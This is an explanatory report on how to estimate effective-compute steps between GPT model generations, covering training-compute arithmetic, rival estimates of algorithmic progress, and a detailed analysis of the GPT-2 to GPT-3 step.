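# Estimated effective-compute steps between frontier AI model generations, from GPT-2 to GPT-6

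## What an effective-compute step is

Effective compute measures how much went into training an AI model. It combines the amount of arithmetic in the training run with the efficiency of the developers' methods, so that models trained in different years with different methods can be compared on one scale. An effective-compute step is the ratio between two models on that scale, usually a model and its predecessor. The best-known sequence of steps runs through OpenAI's numbered GPT models, which are large language models that write text by predicting it piece by piece. Many of the public estimates of what went into training them come from Epoch AI, a research organisation with a database of more than 3,700 AI models.

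The sizes of the steps matter because some people propose to limit how far each new model may exceed the one before it. If more capable systems bring new problems, the thinking goes, those problems should then turn up in small increments, in a model only slightly stronger than one that people already understand. Past steps are the obvious yardstick for such a limit. A cap of 10x would barely bind if earlier generations had differed by 5x, and it would be a drastic change if they had differed by 1,000x. (The European Union's AI Act works differently: as Epoch AI notes, it picks out models above a fixed amount of training compute, however large or small the developer's previous model was.)

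### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the final training run of a released model. It excludes earlier experiments and failed runs, so it is less than the total compute used to develop the model. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that a run of 10²³ FLOP would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices.

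Numbers like these are easier to express in factors of ten, called orders of magnitude (OOMs). A 100x increase is 2 OOMs, and a 3x increase is about half an OOM.

Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, usually the larger stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful. It includes training on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for getting things right.

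For pre-training there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token and produce a prediction, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

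Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, is a good check on the rule because Meta published enough to estimate its training compute in two ways. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI uses the hardware figures instead, multiplying 1.72 million chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and assuming that the chips spent 40% of that capacity on useful work, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates differ by less than 10%. Estimates are much less precise for models whose developers publish neither set of figures.

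The token count in the rule has to include repeats, so a model that reads the same text twice uses twice the compute. In "mixture of experts" models, each token passes through only part of the network, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, counts only the active parts. When counting parameters, Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, whereas the later "Chinchilla" study of 2022 counted all of them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. Those tables grow more slowly than the rest of the network, so the difference in the count is minor for large models.

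### Adding the methods

Effective compute adjusts training compute for improvements, such as a better network design or cleaner data, that let a developer get a better model from the same amount of computation. As Epoch AI uses the term, an innovation is worth the increase in scale a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without it. If a score that used to take 4 × 10²³ FLOP now takes 10²³, the algorithmic multiplier is 4, and a run of 10²³ FLOP with the new methods has an effective compute of 4 × 10²³ FLOP in terms of the old ones. The gain is usually called "algorithmic", though it also covers better data. Anson Ho calls the word a bit of a misnomer for that reason in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

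The step from one model to the next is then a product:

effective-compute step = (new training compute ÷ old training compute) × algorithmic multiplier

Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the two parts add when one counts in OOMs:

log₁₀(step) = log₁₀(compute ratio) + log₁₀(algorithmic multiplier)

In an invented example, a developer trains a model on 10²³ FLOP. Its successor gets 50 times as much, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and uses methods that are 4 times as efficient. The step is 50 × 4 = 200x, or 2.3 OOMs, of which 1.7 come from compute and 0.6 from methods. With the old methods, the developer would have needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the new model. If the true efficiency gain were 2x or 8x instead of 4x, the step would be 100x or 400x. An error of a factor of two in either part changes the total by 0.3 OOMs.

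*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI, was an early use of effective compute on real data. Earlier work had found that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000x between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 25x less compute in 2018. They multiplied the two figures to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, or nearly 7 OOMs in six years. They flagged this as the more speculative part of their paper. The 25x came from one image-recognition task, and they applied it to systems that played games and translated languages.

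Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, give the concept a formal definition. They start from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of scale removes, and the remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to data. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink and the model improves. Ho and colleagues treat better methods as if they gave the model more parameters and more data than it really has. A model from year Y has effective parameters of N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and effective data of D × exp(b(Y − Y₀)), where Y₀ is some reference year and a and b are the rates at which methods improve. Putting both into the rule of thumb for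 training compute gives:

effective compute ≈ 6ND × exp((a + b)(Y − Y₀))

The exponential term is the algorithmic multiplier. Dividing a later model's effective compute by an earlier model's cancels the reference year, Y₀, so the choice of year doesn't affect the result. This leaves the ratio of training compute and the number of years between the two models.

All of this treats the gain from better methods as one number, the same for small and large models, which is a fairly serious simplification. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation that itself relies on effective compute, gives the hypothetical case of an innovation that saves 2x on a tiny model and 10x on a vast one. In the invented example, suppose the new methods save only 2x at the old model's performance and 4x at the new model's. The right multiplier for the step is 4, because the step measures how much compute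 the old methods would have needed to reach the new model's performance. But nobody is going to train a 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model with outdated methods to find that out. It takes less compute to test how little the new methods need to match the old model, and that test would give a multiplier of 2 and a step of 100x.

Hernandez and Brown thought that measurements of this kind probably understate progress, since the largest savings may come from whatever first made a capability possible. They thought that scaling up an early game-playing system to match AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. At some point such figures stop being meaningful. The comparison works best between fairly closely related models, as successive GPT models mostly are.

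### Choices that change the answer

Two people can agree on every fact about a pair of models and still report different steps, depending on what they decide to count.

The size of a step depends on which earlier model it is measured from. Developers often release intermediate versions, such as GPT-3.5 between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts GPT-4 at perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs above GPT-3.5, or roughly 10x to 30x, and the step from GPT-3 would be larger. In the invented example, suppose the developer had also released an intermediate model with 5x the original compute and methods 2x better. The 200x step would then be split into a 10x step and a 20x step. The total increase is the same, but this choice may matter more than any other for a cap, because a limit of 20x per release would rule out the single step and allow the two smaller ones.

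The multiplier depends on how models are dated, because analysts usually calculate it by applying an estimated yearly rate of improvement to the time between the models. Hardly anyone outside a company can run its old and new methods side by side. Ho and colleagues date models by publication, and Epoch AI's database uses the date of publication, announcement or release. But a model's methods are as old as its training run, which can finish months before release. Suppose the 4x in the invented example came from an assumed rate of 2x a year and releases two years apart. If the developer held the older model back for six months and released the newer one immediately, the training runs were two and a half years apart, the multiplier is 5.7 and the step is about 280x. If the delays were reversed, the step is about 140x. If both models waited equally long, the choice of date makes no difference.

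Post-training can enter both halves of the formula. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates the compute-equivalent gain from techniques that developers apply after pre-training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. This gain is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to improve performance as much as the technique did. Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain of more than 5x, and some more than 20x, while the extra training typically used less than 1% of the original run's compute. Adding a 5x gain to the invented example would turn 200x into 1,000x, or 3 OOMs, with almost no change in the FLOP.

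Post-training gains should not routinely be counted in an effective-compute step, because they depend so heavily on the task that no single multiplier can summarize them. The extreme case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues put its gain at more than 3,900x at following instructions, more than 130x on some other language tests, and zero on many more. Ho and colleagues leave post-training out of their estimates. This keeps the number cleaner, but a step based on it probably understates the improvement users see on the tasks that post-training targets.

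Post-training used to take so little compute that it could be left out of the compute ratio. That is less safe for newer models that developers train at length to reason before they answer. If the new model in the invented example used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, and its predecessor used almost none for post-training, the compute ratio would be 100x instead of 50x and the step would be 400x, not counting any gains from better post-training methods. Ho writes in the Epoch AI post that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable growth trend.

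## How algorithmic progress is turned into a multiplier

The best-known estimate for calculating algorithmic multipliers comes from Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates range from less than 2x to 60x a year, partly because they measure different things.

### From 231 models to one halving time

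Ho and colleagues gathered test results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers. In each test, a model reads a standard text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles, and tries to predict each next token. Its average error is the L in the scaling law. They also needed each model's publication date, parameter count and training set size, which were available for 231 models. In the main analysis, they used at most three models from any one paper, so that one team's near-identical models wouldn't count many times.

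If methods never improved, two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens would make the same errors regardless of their dates. When the later model does better, only the equation's terms that make parameters and data more effective each year can account for the difference. Fitting the equation means searching for the constants, including the yearly rates a and b, that bring its predictions closest to the errors of all the models.

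The rates then give doubling times. Effective parameters double every ln 2 ÷ a years, and effective data every ln 2 ÷ b years. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the growth rates add:

1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data)

If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months. Equivalently, the compute needed for a given result would halve every 8 months.

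Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each version to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing one. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3, which Epoch AI rounds to 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14. Pooling the ten best versions barely changes the central estimate (7.8 months) but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. In 2026 Anson Ho, the paper's first author, reported for Epoch AI that updated data had also widened the interval on the original estimate, to between 1.5x and 64x a year, where 64x is equivalent to a halving every 2 months.

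To apply a halving time to a pair of models, count how many halvings fit between them:

multiplier = 2^(months between models ÷ halving time in months)

For two models released 24 months apart, an 8-month halving time gives a multiplier of 2^(24/8) = 8x, or 0.9 OOMs. A 5-month halving time gives 28x, and a 14-month one gives 3.3x. If progress is stated as a yearly rate r instead, the multiplier is r^(months/12). An 8-month halving time is equivalent to a yearly rate of 2.8x, which people usually round to 3x.

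Because time is in the exponent, an error in the rate causes a larger error in the multiplier over a longer gap. The two ends of the 5-to-14-month interval give multipliers that differ by a factor of about 8 for models two years apart, and by about 70 for models four years apart. Ho and colleagues also warn that their fit works over several years but can't give reliable figures for shorter periods or for particular inventions, and some GPT releases are only a year or two apart.

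The fit also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result a lot in either direction. Anson Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be up to 9x slower than the paper's estimate.

### One invention that kept gaining value

Extrapolating Ho and colleagues' rate from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods had the same effect as 22,000 times more compute, though they never directly observed a gain that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions that could explain the implied gain.

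Researchers started by removing modern components from a small Transformer, the type of network behind every GPT model, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most made a difference of less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the Transformer design itself, gives a total of 21.7x, but the gains overlapped, so the whole package delivered only 7.9x.

The Transformer design mattered much more in larger training runs. Before 2017, many leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, none above 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy error target and 29x as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves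 gave an advantage of about 77x at the scale of 2017's training runs and, even for an early-style Transformer, 352x at the scale of 2023's, around 10²² FLOP.

The same invention gave a larger gain each year because developers kept using it in bigger runs. In a fit that estimates progress by date, this can easily appear as a steady stream of new ideas. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation uses the same exponents, α and β, for LSTMs and Transformers, so it cannot directly represent an advantage that grows with scale. They also tested versions whose exponents change over time, and those predicted the data nearly as well.

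Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year. The switch to Transformers contributed 352x, and the 2022 Chinchilla study contributed another 3.7x by correcting earlier advice on how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. Counted in OOMs, these two advances make up 88% of the total.

A constant yearly rate is seriously problematic for the GPT series because each effective-compute step is measured against the older model. That model is already a Transformer, so the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs doesn't count towards the step. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series gains about 63% a year in efficiency when measured against an LSTM, but none when measured against an ordinary Transformer, over which it has a constant 2x advantage.

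Their figures allow a rough estimate of the gains left for Transformers without the 352x. These are 3.7x from Chinchilla and 2.6x from inventions whose value doesn't depend on scale. If all of these gains came after the Transformer, they multiply to about 10x in the six years from 2017 to 2023, or 1.5x a year. An 8-month halving time would give 512x over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues left out better data (up to 3x) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.7x) because they found the published estimates too uncertain. Including both at full value raises the total to about 50x, or 1.9x a year.

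This kind of progress is also uneven. The Chinchilla correction, which Ho and colleagues estimate was worth 2x to 4x, belongs entirely to the first model that adopted it. A constant rate would spread that gain across earlier and later models.

The extrapolation is the weak point. Anson Ho objects that the LSTM experiments all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions reach up to 10²³, and the way gains grow with scale might change over that range. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning. Still, Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), points in the same direction, estimating progress at about 1.6x a year with data and model size held fixed.

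### Other data, other rates

Several groups have tried to find the rate without relying on Ho and colleagues' text-prediction tests.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), also led by Gundlach, measures how fast prices fell in 2024 and 2025 for running a model that reaches a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. Because profit margins distort prices, it covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies compete to sell access to. Dividing out the falling price of hardware leaves an improvement of about 3x a year. For one benchmark of graduate-level science questions, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22x, with a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x.

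The match with Ho and colleagues' 3x offers only limited reassurance, because this figure tracks the cost of using a model, not of training it. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, for example by training a small model on far more text than is usual for its size. A drop in price could therefore come with a rise in training compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They first looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. There the time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.45, so 10x the compute gave about 2.8x the horizon. This makes it possible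 to work backwards:

growth from methods = (growth in time horizon ÷ 0.45) − growth in compute

All three growth rates are logarithmic, so the subtraction is the same as dividing one multiplier by another. For example, in round numbers, a horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3x a year, which would take about 14x more effective compute. If training compute grew 4x, methods supplied the remaining factor of about 3.4x. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5x from their own data, and their 95% interval works out to about 2x to 37x. Unlike Ho and colleagues' rate, theirs includes some of the gains from post-training. It depends heavily on two model families being typical of the rest.

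Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C. They then assume that

C = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they use three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four sizes in each, and average the results to get 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x.

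That figure is very sensitive to k. If added compute raises capability less, better methods must account for more of the progress. Llama 2 alone would give 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 would give 20x. The full range is 1x to 50x. Tracking the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones gives about 9x.

The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher fitted a line through the compute used by the first model to reach that level and by each later model that reached it with record low compute. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16× a year. The average rate, weighted by his confidence in each line, is about 60× a year.

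The individual lines range from 2x to about 30,000x a year. As MIRI's post explains, the steepest starts with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less about a week later, which is too short a time for better methods to explain the difference. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that a commenter thought inefficient, lowers the weighted average to 44x but leaves the median at 16x. Scher's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

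The last column of this table squares each yearly rate to get the multiplier for two models 24 months apart.

| Source | What it tracks | Rate per year | Over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains over an LSTM, from experiments | 2.1x | 4x |
| Ho and colleagues | Text-prediction error | 2.8x (1.8x to 5.3x) | 8x (3x to 28x) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open-weight models | about 3x | 9x |
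| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | 3.5x (2x to 37x) | 12x (4x to 1,400x) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | 6x (1x to 50x) | 36x (1x to 2,500x) |
| MIRI | Compute to match an earlier model | 16x to 60x | 256x to 3,600x |

### Catching up and pushing ahead

MIRI's rate measures how quickly compute requirements fall for catching up to a level that some model has already reached. An effective-compute step is about pushing the frontier to a new level. Scher draws this distinction himself and says that his figures are about catching up.

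Followers know that a result is possible, and often roughly how the leader achieved it. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, which is called distillation. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the older model BERT while using 3% of its training compute. The usual way of counting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so this looks like a gain of more than 30x. Ho points out that distillation of this kind doesn't help anyone get beyond the best existing teacher. Newer models may also score well on benchmarks partly because their developers trained them with those benchmarks in mind.

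The catch-up rate can also be lower than the frontier rate. This would happen if new methods help most in very large runs, or if returns to compute fall so steeply at the frontier that old methods would need far more compute to go any further. MIRI's rate could therefore be higher or lower than the frontier rate. But because it owes so much to distillation, it is a poor guide to the steps between successive flagship GPT models, which are mostly advances at the frontier.

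### Byrnes's critique and the replies

Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that three similar figures for algorithmic progress agree by coincidence. The figures are Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time, the 3x a year from prices, and a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

He accepts the price figure but thinks distillation explains most of it. He follows Gundlach and colleagues on the 8-month figure. Suppose developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger until 2025. If the advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold with scale, Ho and colleagues' method would show a 10x improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed since 2018.

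Byrnes suspects that Amodei's guess involves double counting. Say a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut the share of their capacity that does useful work from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. The company might call that a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but an outsider who has already counted the extra chips would count the same compute twice by including that gain.

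His own estimate is that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the Transformer and Chinchilla, total less than 10x, or about 30% a year. He says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model. His estimate covers less than an algorithmic multiplier would, because he treats better data separately.

One of Byrnes's checks gives a rough estimate of data's contribution. A recent project called nanochat matched GPT-2 for about $73. The original cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600x in seven years. Byrnes guesses that 6x came from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from using it better, 5x from learning algorithms and 8x from data. Only the last two belong in the multiplier, and together they make 40x, or 1.7x a year.

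A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a few of the field's inventions. One of the newer training methods they left out may be worth 2x by itself. A co-author replied that the paper stops in mid-2023 because its purpose is to explain Ho and colleagues' figure.

The same commenter compared Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, with two families of models that other groups released in 2023. Gopher reached the same score on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes suspects Gopher had better data. A formula based on dates would have predicted that the newer models were more efficient.

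Another commenter defended the original method, pointing out that Ho and colleagues' data include many models from after 2018, of different sizes and dates. If later models had been no better for the same compute, the fit should in principle have shown no progress. The commenter conceded that time and compute rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy. Byrnes answered that he wasn't accusing Ho and colleagues of a mistake, only saying that their result is easy to misread.

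Anson Ho published a reassessment about two weeks after Byrnes's revised post. He now thinks that better data and scale-dependent inventions both explain much of what his own paper measured. He still estimates progress at around 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He finds it odd that this would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, because their designs are fairly similar. But he also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this more easily than inventions that help only in larger training runs.

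For pre-training, 3x a year is a reasonable convention for the GPT steps, though it is not a measurement of those particular models. Using Gundlach and colleagues' accounting would lower the rate to 1.5x to 2x a year. Giving more weight to benchmark scores and including some post-training would raise it to 6x or more. For models two years apart, the multiplier would be about 2 to 4 at the lower rates and at least 36 at the higher ones.

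## From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 about 16 months later. It published GPT-3's size and the length of its training run, which makes this the best documented step in the series. By the usual estimates, GPT-3 used roughly 75 times as much training compute as GPT-2, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44x to 270x because OpenAI never reported how long GPT-2 trained. People who also account for better methods usually estimate the increase in effective compute at about 300x.

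### GPT-3's training compute

The paper that introduced GPT-3 contains both numbers that the rule of thumb needs. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe a model with 175 billion parameters that they trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3. The close match with the estimate suggests that both figures come from the same kind of count. The match therefore confirms the estimate's inputs, but the reported figure isn't an independent measurement of the operations the chips performed.

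The 300 billion tokens already include repeats. OpenAI had collected about 500 billion tokens and sampled more heavily from the parts it considered better, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web pages.

### GPT-2's missing number

The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on WebText, 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. To convert gigabytes into tokens, one can use an extended version of WebText, from which Kaplan and colleagues got 22.9 billion tokens out of 96 GB. At the same rate, the original comes to about 9.5 billion tokens, or 10 billion in round numbers. One pass through it would take:

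6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ = 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

GPT-2's training compute is this figure times the number of epochs, or passes over the training data, but the number of epochs is unknown. At the time, models were normally trained on the same text many times. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) lists 100 epochs for the first GPT and 40 for Google's BERT. For GPT-2 it gives only a guess of "20 or 100", which leaves the model's training compute uncertain by a factor of five.

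GPT-2's training compute is usually quoted as about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take about 44 passes over the training data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses this figure in the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness* and credits it to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's database has also listed a guess of 100 passes over 3 billion tokens, which gives 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, but 3 billion tokens is far too few for 40 GB of text. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) worked backwards from someone else's report and got about 42 passes, though he calls the numbers shaky.

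The table shows the FLOP figure and ratio implied by each assumption. Both were calculated for this report, using 1.5 billion parameters for GPT-2 and 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3.

| Assumption about GPT-2 | Tokens read | GPT-2's training compute | GPT-3 ÷ GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length as Kaplan and colleagues' standard run | 131 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 270x |
| Komatsuzaki's lower guess, 20 passes | 159 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 220x |
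| 100 passes over 3 billion tokens | 300 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 116x |
| Thomas's 42 passes | 420 billion | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 83x |
| The usual figure | 444 billion | 4 × 10²¹ | 79x |
| Komatsuzaki's higher guess, 100 passes | 795 billion | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 44x |

Rounding GPT-3's compute down to 3 × 10²³ FLOP changes the ratio from 79x to the familiar 75x. Komatsuzaki's figures imply that WebText had only about 8 billion tokens. If it had 10 billion, his 20 passes would take 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the ratio would be 174x.

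The first row describes what OpenAI researchers considered an ordinary training run about a year after GPT-2, not GPT-2's own training. Such a run had 250,000 steps of roughly half a million tokens each.

There is weak evidence that the usual figure of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 is too high. It implies that GPT-2 read more tokens than GPT-3 did, but Brown and colleagues write that they scaled up the length of training along with the size of the model. If they were counting length in tokens, GPT-2 read fewer than 300 billion, and the ratio of GPT-3's training compute to GPT-2's is above 116x. This evidence is only one loosely worded sentence, but it favours the 20-pass guess over the 100-pass one.

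GPT-2's performance does little to settle the question. Thomas trains small GPT-2-style models at home, and some of them predict text better than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 but follow instructions worse. He suspected the reason was that OpenAI had trained for longer. When he doubled the length of his own training run, his model got better at prediction, but its score for following instructions rose only from 17.5 to 18.8, compared with 25.7 for OpenAI's model.

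### How much the methods added

Aschenbrenner calls the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 "basically a simple scaleup" and cites the GPT-3 paper. On this view, the algorithmic multiplier is close to 1, and the whole step is about 75x, or 1.9 orders of magnitude.

Alternatively, we can apply the average rate of progress. With an 8-month halving time, 16 months of progress give a multiplier of 2^(16/8) = 4x, and the step becomes 300x, or 2.5 OOMs. The 5-to-14-month interval for the halving time gives multipliers from 2.2x to 9x, and totals from about 165x to 690x. A published spreadsheet estimates 325x for the same pair of models, but it doesn't add independent support because it uses the same compute figures and a similar rate of progress (3x a year, or 4.3x over 16 months).

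Ho and colleagues, who estimated this halving time, also tried to separate the contributions of scale and better methods to particular improvements. For each pair of models, they calculated how much each factor lowers the predicted error, averaged over the possible orders of adding the factors. They didn't publish a result for GPT-2 to GPT-3, and their nearest comparisons start from an early Transformer from 2018. By their estimate, better methods account for about 5% of the improvement between that model and GPT-2, and about 7% of the improvement between it and GPT-3. These are shares of different totals, so subtracting them doesn't give the share for GPT-2 to GPT-3.

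The published coefficients allow a rough calculation. Going from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters shrinks the parameter term in the equation by 28%, while 16 months of better methods shrink it by only 0.5%. Going from 10 billion to 300 billion tokens of text shrinks the data term by 13%, while better methods shrink it by 5%. If the two terms start out about equal, better methods account for roughly a tenth of the improvement.

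The same equation can give both a tenth of the improvement and a 4x multiplier because the two figures measure different things. Nearly all of the 4x comes from data. The coefficients imply that one token in mid-2020 was as useful to a model as about 3.3 tokens in early 2019, while one parameter was as useful as only 1.08. In this equation, more data lowers the error less than the same increase in parameters does, so even a large gain in the usefulness of data lowers the error only modestly.

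None of this measures GPT-3's own methods, and neither of the equation's two coefficients for progress over time is statistically significant by itself. So it is more useful to look at what OpenAI changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's network design for GPT-3, except that in alternate layers each token could draw only on nearby tokens instead of all the earlier ones.

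The data changed much more. OpenAI cut 45 TB of compressed web text down to 570 GB by keeping the pages that most resembled high-quality writing. It also removed near-duplicates and added books and Wikipedia. Some of these changes probably made each token more useful, though "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" doesn't measure by how much.

OpenAI also changed how it divided compute between parameters and tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, while Komatsuzaki's guesses for GPT-2 imply 106 or 530. The Chinchilla study later found that about 20 is best. By that standard, OpenAI went from far too many tokens per parameter to far too few, and it's unclear whether the change was an improvement.

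### The cost of reading the same text again

The change most likely to have mattered is that GPT-3 was trained with little repetition of its data. No part of its dataset was used more than 3.4 times, whereas GPT-2 was probably trained on all of WebText at least 20 times.

To test the effect of repetition on a small scale, Komatsuzaki trained a model with 45 million parameters for 65,000 steps, making ten passes over the same text. An identical model that always got new text reached the same error in 20,000 steps, a saving of 3.3x. For a smaller model, the saving was 1.9x. He speculated that avoiding repetition and choosing a better model size might together cut the compute needed to train BERT or GPT-2 by as much as 10x.

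Repeating training data a few times does little harm. When Thomas doubled his training run, a second pass over the same 3.2 billion tokens worked almost exactly as well as 3.2 billion new ones. But Ho and colleagues cite research in which the benefit drops sharply after four passes, and Aschenbrenner cites a finding that it falls quickly towards zero after 16 passes.

This makes the missing number less important. Suppose GPT-2's first 16 passes counted in full and the rest added nothing. Its useful compute would then be 16 × 9 × 10¹⁹ = 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP whether it made 20 passes, 44 or 100, and GPT-3 would be about 220x ahead. More passes would lower the raw ratio but waste more compute, and the two effects would cancel out. The real cutoff is less sharp, and nobody has measured it for GPT-2 itself, so 220x is only a rough guide.

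GPT-2 and GPT-3 have such similar recipes that the raw compute ratio is a better starting point than a multiplier based on the time between them. The two largest advances behind the average rate of progress don't fall between these models, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the Chinchilla correction came two years after GPT-3. But leaving the ratio unadjusted ignores GPT-3's better and fresher data. Correcting for repeated data alone raises the usual 75x to as much as 220x. The slower rates of 1.5x to 2x a year, based on Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, would give 130x to 190x.

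The conventional 300x estimate is therefore probably a bit high. It is still possible, since the filtering may have helped too, and GPT-2's compute may have been well below 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Either way, most of the increase in effective compute came from scale.

### Why the jump came so fast

A 75x increase in 16 months is about 25x a year. Rahman and colleagues use a trend of 4x a year for the largest training runs, which would have given about 6x over the same period.

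OpenAI could move this fast because GPT-2 had used far less hardware than was already available. In 2017, two years before GPT-2 came out, DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each used more than 10²³ FLOP in training, at least 25 times the usual estimate for GPT-2. GPT-3 used only about three times 10²³ FLOP.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 chips, in part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilization for V100s when estimating another OpenAI model's compute, which comes to about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip per day. At that rate, 1,000 V100s could do 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in a little over a day, but would need about 97 days to train GPT-3.

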